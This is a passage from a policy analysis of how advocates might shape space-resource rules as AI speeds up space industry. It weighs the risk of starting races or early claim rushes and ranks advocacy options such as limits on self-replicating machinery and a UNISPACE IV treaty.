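On November 19, 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A space agreement presented as AI regulation might therefore appeal to the UN but be rejected by the United States, which can block consensus at COPUOS.

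American officials might be more interested in a rule about asteroids if advocates argued that it would stop China from taking them. But that argument would make Chinese officials suspicious of the rule, and it might persuade the Americans to take the asteroids first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American program to build one.

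Stone takes this danger seriously enough to have held back his model of Dyson swarm construction, partly because he is unsure whether it is safe to argue publicly that a swarm is easier to build than people thought. One reader saw no danger. Technology executives already talk about Dyson swarms, so advocates are unlikely to give them the idea, but they may give it to military planners. If starting a race would do twice as much harm as a good rule would do good, a campaign that made the rule one percentage point more likely would do net harm by making a race more than half a percentage point more likely.

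Proposed limits can also make people rush to act before the limits apply. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that some landowners in North Carolina cut their pines early to keep protected woodpeckers from settling there and bringing restrictions. A mining company that expected a ban on new claims in 2030 would have the same reason to make its claims in 2029. Governments could weaken this incentive by announcing at the start of talks that the eventual agreement will not recognize claims made after the announcement.

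Advocates can lower these risks by discussing limits and verification instead of how much a winner could gain, and by approaching American and Chinese experts at about the same time. They have no good reason to publish construction plans.

### How the options compare

The table ranks the options using subjective ratings on four criteria: the chance of influencing a decision by the end of 2028, the effect on large-scale claims if the option works, the cost, and the likely harm if it backfires. The first and last criteria count most because advocates can afford several cheap projects but may be unable to undo a bad rule.

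| Rank | Action | Chance of influencing a decision | Effect if it works | Cost | Harm if it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuade space lawyers that AI could shorten the timetable | Moderate | Indirect, but helps most other actions | Low | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Research definitions, limits and verification | Moderate | Indirect | Low | Low |
| 3 | Extend registration and monitoring to industry in space | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low for rules, over $1 billion for a telescope | Low |
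| 4 | Seek American limits on self-replicating machinery | Low to moderate | High while the limits last | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 | Add a clause on missions beyond the solar system | Low | High, but only for other stars | Low | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Add language on scale to the UN principles | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| 7 | Campaign for a binding treaty at UNISPACE IV | Very low | High | High | Moderate to high |

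Advocates who are confident that the United States will move first should make American limits their top priority. Those who care mainly about distant galaxies should rank the clause on other stars higher, if they think it could last.

The ranking also differs from the order in which advocates would have to act. Lawyers will still be open to persuasion in 2028, but the wording of the UN principles may be settled by mid-2027. Anyone who already has a good relationship with a delegation should probably start with the principles.
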